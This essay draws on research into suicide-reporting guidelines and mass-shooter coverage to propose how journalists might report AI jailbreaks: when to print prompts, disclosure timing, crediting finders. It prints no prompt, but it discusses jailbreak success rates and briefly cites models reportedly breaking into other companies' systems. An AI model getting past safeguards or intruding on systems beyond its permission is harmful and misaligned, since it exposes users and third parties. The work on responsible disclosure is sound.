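The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Association for Suicide Prevention publish guidelines for reporting on suicide. The 14 recommendations in the 2023 edition advise journalists to leave out the method and location, avoid leading the news with the story, avoid sensational headlines, take particular care when reporting celebrity suicides, and tell readers where to find help. The guidelines are generally voluntary, though some countries' professional codes for journalists include similar rules.

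*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, stories were 33% more likely to leave out the method (95% interval 15% to 53%), more likely to include accurate information about suicide, and less likely to blame it on a single cause. The researchers found no clear change for the other recommendations, including the one against making suicide the top story. Journalists seem more willing to drop a detail than to give a story less prominence.

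Only three of the studies measured suicides. Their combined estimate was a 3% reduction, with an interval from a 16% reduction to an 11% increase, so guidelines may save many lives or none. The largest reduction was in Austria, mainly in regions where the press worked closely with the people who wrote the guidelines. Several members of the research team had worked on the original studies. The interval is too wide to support their view that guidelines "cause no harm".

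A German experiment shows how hard it is to test such guidelines. In 2019 Arendt and colleagues offered online training to 63 newsrooms, and 22 took part. The researchers then analyzed 4,015 articles about suicide from before and after the training. Overall, 51% gave the method or location, although guidelines against this had existed for years. Only 3% described someone who had overcome a crisis, and the training did not increase that share.

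The number of articles that mentioned a method or location fell by about half after each of two rounds of training. But newsrooms that had declined the training improved about as much as those that accepted it, so the training may not have caused the drop.

Arendt and colleagues also compared the number of days with unusually many such articles. These "spikes" rose from 9 to 15 in the untrained newsrooms and stayed at 4 in the trained ones. They report the difference as significant (p = 0.019), but they used a test for paired observations, and the spikes are not paired. Fisher's exact test, which suits this kind of comparison, gives p = 0.68, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

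The paper tentatively estimates that the training prevented 17 suicides in a year in the five German states with participating local newsrooms. A second analysis of the same data found that the gap between the other states and these five grew by 32 suicides a month, or about 386 a year. Training 22 newsrooms is unlikely to have had an effect that large. The two groups of states probably differed for other reasons, so the smaller estimate is also doubtful.

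Similar campaigns address news coverage of mass shooters. No Notoriety, for example, asks the media not to publicize killers' names and pictures unnecessarily. Jetter and Walker cite a proposal by the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis to leave out names and pictures but "report everything else". Jetter and Walker wrote in 2018 that the media had largely failed to report on mass shootings more cautiously. They also cite a survey in which reporters agreed that the coverage had become sensational but still strongly supported it.

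Nobody seems to have shown that leaving out shooters' names prevents shootings. Jetter and Walker measured the amount of coverage, not its content, so their results can't show whether a long report that omits the name is safer than a short one that includes it. They suggest that shooters mainly copy others rather than seek fame. If so, omitting the name might have little effect.

### What readers can learn from a jailbreak story

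Any news story about a jailbreak could make a reader want to try one, but only a story that includes the technique or prompt reduces the skill needed. This distinction matters less in suicide reporting, because the subway suicides in Vienna required no expertise.

In Tensor Trust, texts that players had received succeeded 16.4% of the time and new ones 4.1%, which gives some idea of how much a prompt might help. Suppose a news story leads to 1,000 jailbreak attempts with the same success rates. If the story included the prompt, 164 would succeed, and if it did not, 41 would. If it included the prompt but reached half as many people, 82 would succeed, so leaving out the prompt would prevent more successes than halving the audience.

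The example assumes that printing the prompt does not change the number of attempts. A ready-made prompt would probably attract more people, because trying it takes seconds. But readers of a story without the prompt may search for it. If the story gives the jailbreak's nickname, or names a finder whose latest post on X contains the full text, leaving out the prompt achieves very little.

Guidelines for reporting on suicide have a similar rule about locations. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* groups the risky features of suicide stories into method, location, details that help readers identify with the person, and prominence. For a jailbreak, the "location" could be the forum that hosts the prompt or the name of another model it still works on. An editor might blur the prompt in a screenshot but still reveal where to find it by linking to the original thread.

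Details that encourage readers to identify with the jailbreaker are harder to judge. A flattering profile could attract imitators who want the same attention. It could also attract people who go on to report flaws responsibly, whereas flattering coverage of a suicide has no comparable benefit.

The suicide research also suggests that some stories can prevent imitation. A story about a jailbreak that failed, or that led to people losing their accounts, might discourage readers from trying. Readers might just as easily take it as a challenge, and nobody has tested which effect is stronger.

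### What guidance for AI stories could look like

Journalists appear to have no established guidance on how to report jailbreaks or AI misuse. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The S in LLM stands for security* advises newsrooms on using AI tools safely, which is a different problem. Existing rules are mostly for companies and researchers. For example, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) analyzes the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. A reporter who learns of a jailbreak from a public post has not agreed to such a policy.

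The indirect evidence would support something like this:

| Situation | Report that it exists? | Explain the technique? | Print the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It still works and could help someone cause serious harm | Yes, after warning the developer | No | No |
| It still works, but the results are trivial | Yes | Usually | Only if the story needs it |
| One developer has fixed it, but it may work on other models | Yes | After the others have had time to respond | No |
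| Every affected developer has fixed it | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

The right-hand column has the best support, because imitation of the reported method is the clearest result in the suicide research and copied prompts worked better in Tensor Trust. Support for reporting that a jailbreak exists is weaker. Publicity about celebrity suicides increased the total number of suicides, so publicity about jailbreaks might also prompt additional attempts. But users and regulators can't respond to a flaw they don't know about, and most people who learn only that a jailbreak exists will probably fail to reproduce it.

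Holding a story, like a finder's embargo, makes sense mainly if the developer is working on a fix. A reporter can ask the developer when the fix will be ready and check whether it works before publishing the technique.

Open-weight models may never be fully fixed, so waiting longer to publish will not make the journalist's decision easier. The journalist still has to weigh how useful the technique is to defenders against how much harm it could do.

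It is difficult to judge a jailbreak's severity from a screenshot. Anthropic does not try to block every request related to hacking, because defenders need many of the same answers, so the model may have written a frightening piece of code even without the jailbreak. Before calling a jailbreak dangerous, a reporter could show an independent expert the full prompt, without publishing it, and ask whether the answer is correct, whether it is easy to find elsewhere, and whether other models give it without a jailbreak.

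Finders deserve credit, partly because the prospect of it may give them a reason to wait before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to help researchers disclose their work publicly, with attribution, once the embargo ends. Similarly, a newspaper could name the finder but link to a description of the work instead of the prompt. If the prompt is still on the finder's public profile and still works, it would be safer to leave out the name until the developer fixes the flaw. The argument for naming people is weaker in cases of misuse. A criminal selling a jailbroken service would probably welcome the publicity, so a story can usually describe the service without naming it.

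Scotti Requena and colleagues think that guidelines for reporting on suicide work better when journalists help develop them. AI companies have an interest in less coverage of their failures, so journalists would have good reason to distrust reporting rules that the companies wrote. The companies could still help by providing a contact whom reporters can reach quickly to check whether a flaw still works.

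### The case for fuller coverage

Publicity can get flaws fixed. Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made software companies patch sooner, and X restricted Grok's image tool while the flood of sexualized pictures was in the news. Victims and governments were also complaining, so we can't tell how much the press contributed to X's decision. But a company that ignores a researcher's email might still answer a newspaper. Most of the pressure from news coverage comes from reporting the flaw and its consequences, so leaving out the prompt should not reduce it much.

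Some users need to know more than that a jailbreak exists. A company that runs a customer service chatbot, for example, may have to test whether a new technique works against it. Publishing the technique is the quickest way to reach such companies, but it also reaches attackers. A clearinghouse could send the technique to the companies directly, although small firms that nobody thinks to notify would still depend on the news.

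Coverage also exposes false claims by developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity of jailbreaks because they advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. Google and Meta did not confirm that their models had broken into other companies' systems until journalists asked about the incidents or reported them. A norm against covering AI flaws would have made it easier to keep those cases quiet.

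Jailbreakers exaggerate too, and withholding all the details can protect them from scrutiny. The dispute over Fable 5 was about what Amazon's researchers had obtained and whether weaker models could produce it. Readers could not have judged whether the government had overreacted from a story that said only that somebody had found a dangerous jailbreak. A journalist can describe what a model produced, how often the jailbreak worked in repeated tests and who checked it, without explaining how to reproduce it. Readers would have to trust the checker, which is a drawback, but most of them could not have judged the prompt themselves.

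The most common objection to withholding a jailbreak prompt from news coverage is probably that the prompt is already public. MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* quotes the researcher Shayne Longpre as saying that some jailbreakers share their methods on X. If a prompt has already reached most of the people likely to use it, leaving it out of a news story protects hardly anyone. This is especially true of organized groups. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and such a group does not depend on news coverage for its methods.

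A prompt can be public without being widely known. If 2,000 people have seen a post and a newspaper has a million readers, printing the prompt could increase its audience 500 times. Those readers are less likely than the post's original audience to be looking for a jailbreak, so the number of imitators would grow by less than that. The growth could still be large, particularly among casual users, who are the most likely to try something because they saw it in the news. Before deciding whether to print a prompt, an outlet can check how far it has spread. If it has spread widely, the outlet can report that without reprinting the prompt.

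Newsrooms could test the effects of jailbreak coverage instead of relying on evidence about suicide. Several outlets could agree to cover only jailbreaks that the developer has already fixed, and decide at random whether each story explains the general technique. The developer could then count the attempts that resemble the technique after each kind of story. Because the fix would block these attempts, the experiment could measure imitation with little risk of harm. It would work best if the outlets published at about the same time, since a single detailed story elsewhere could spread the technique to all of their readers.
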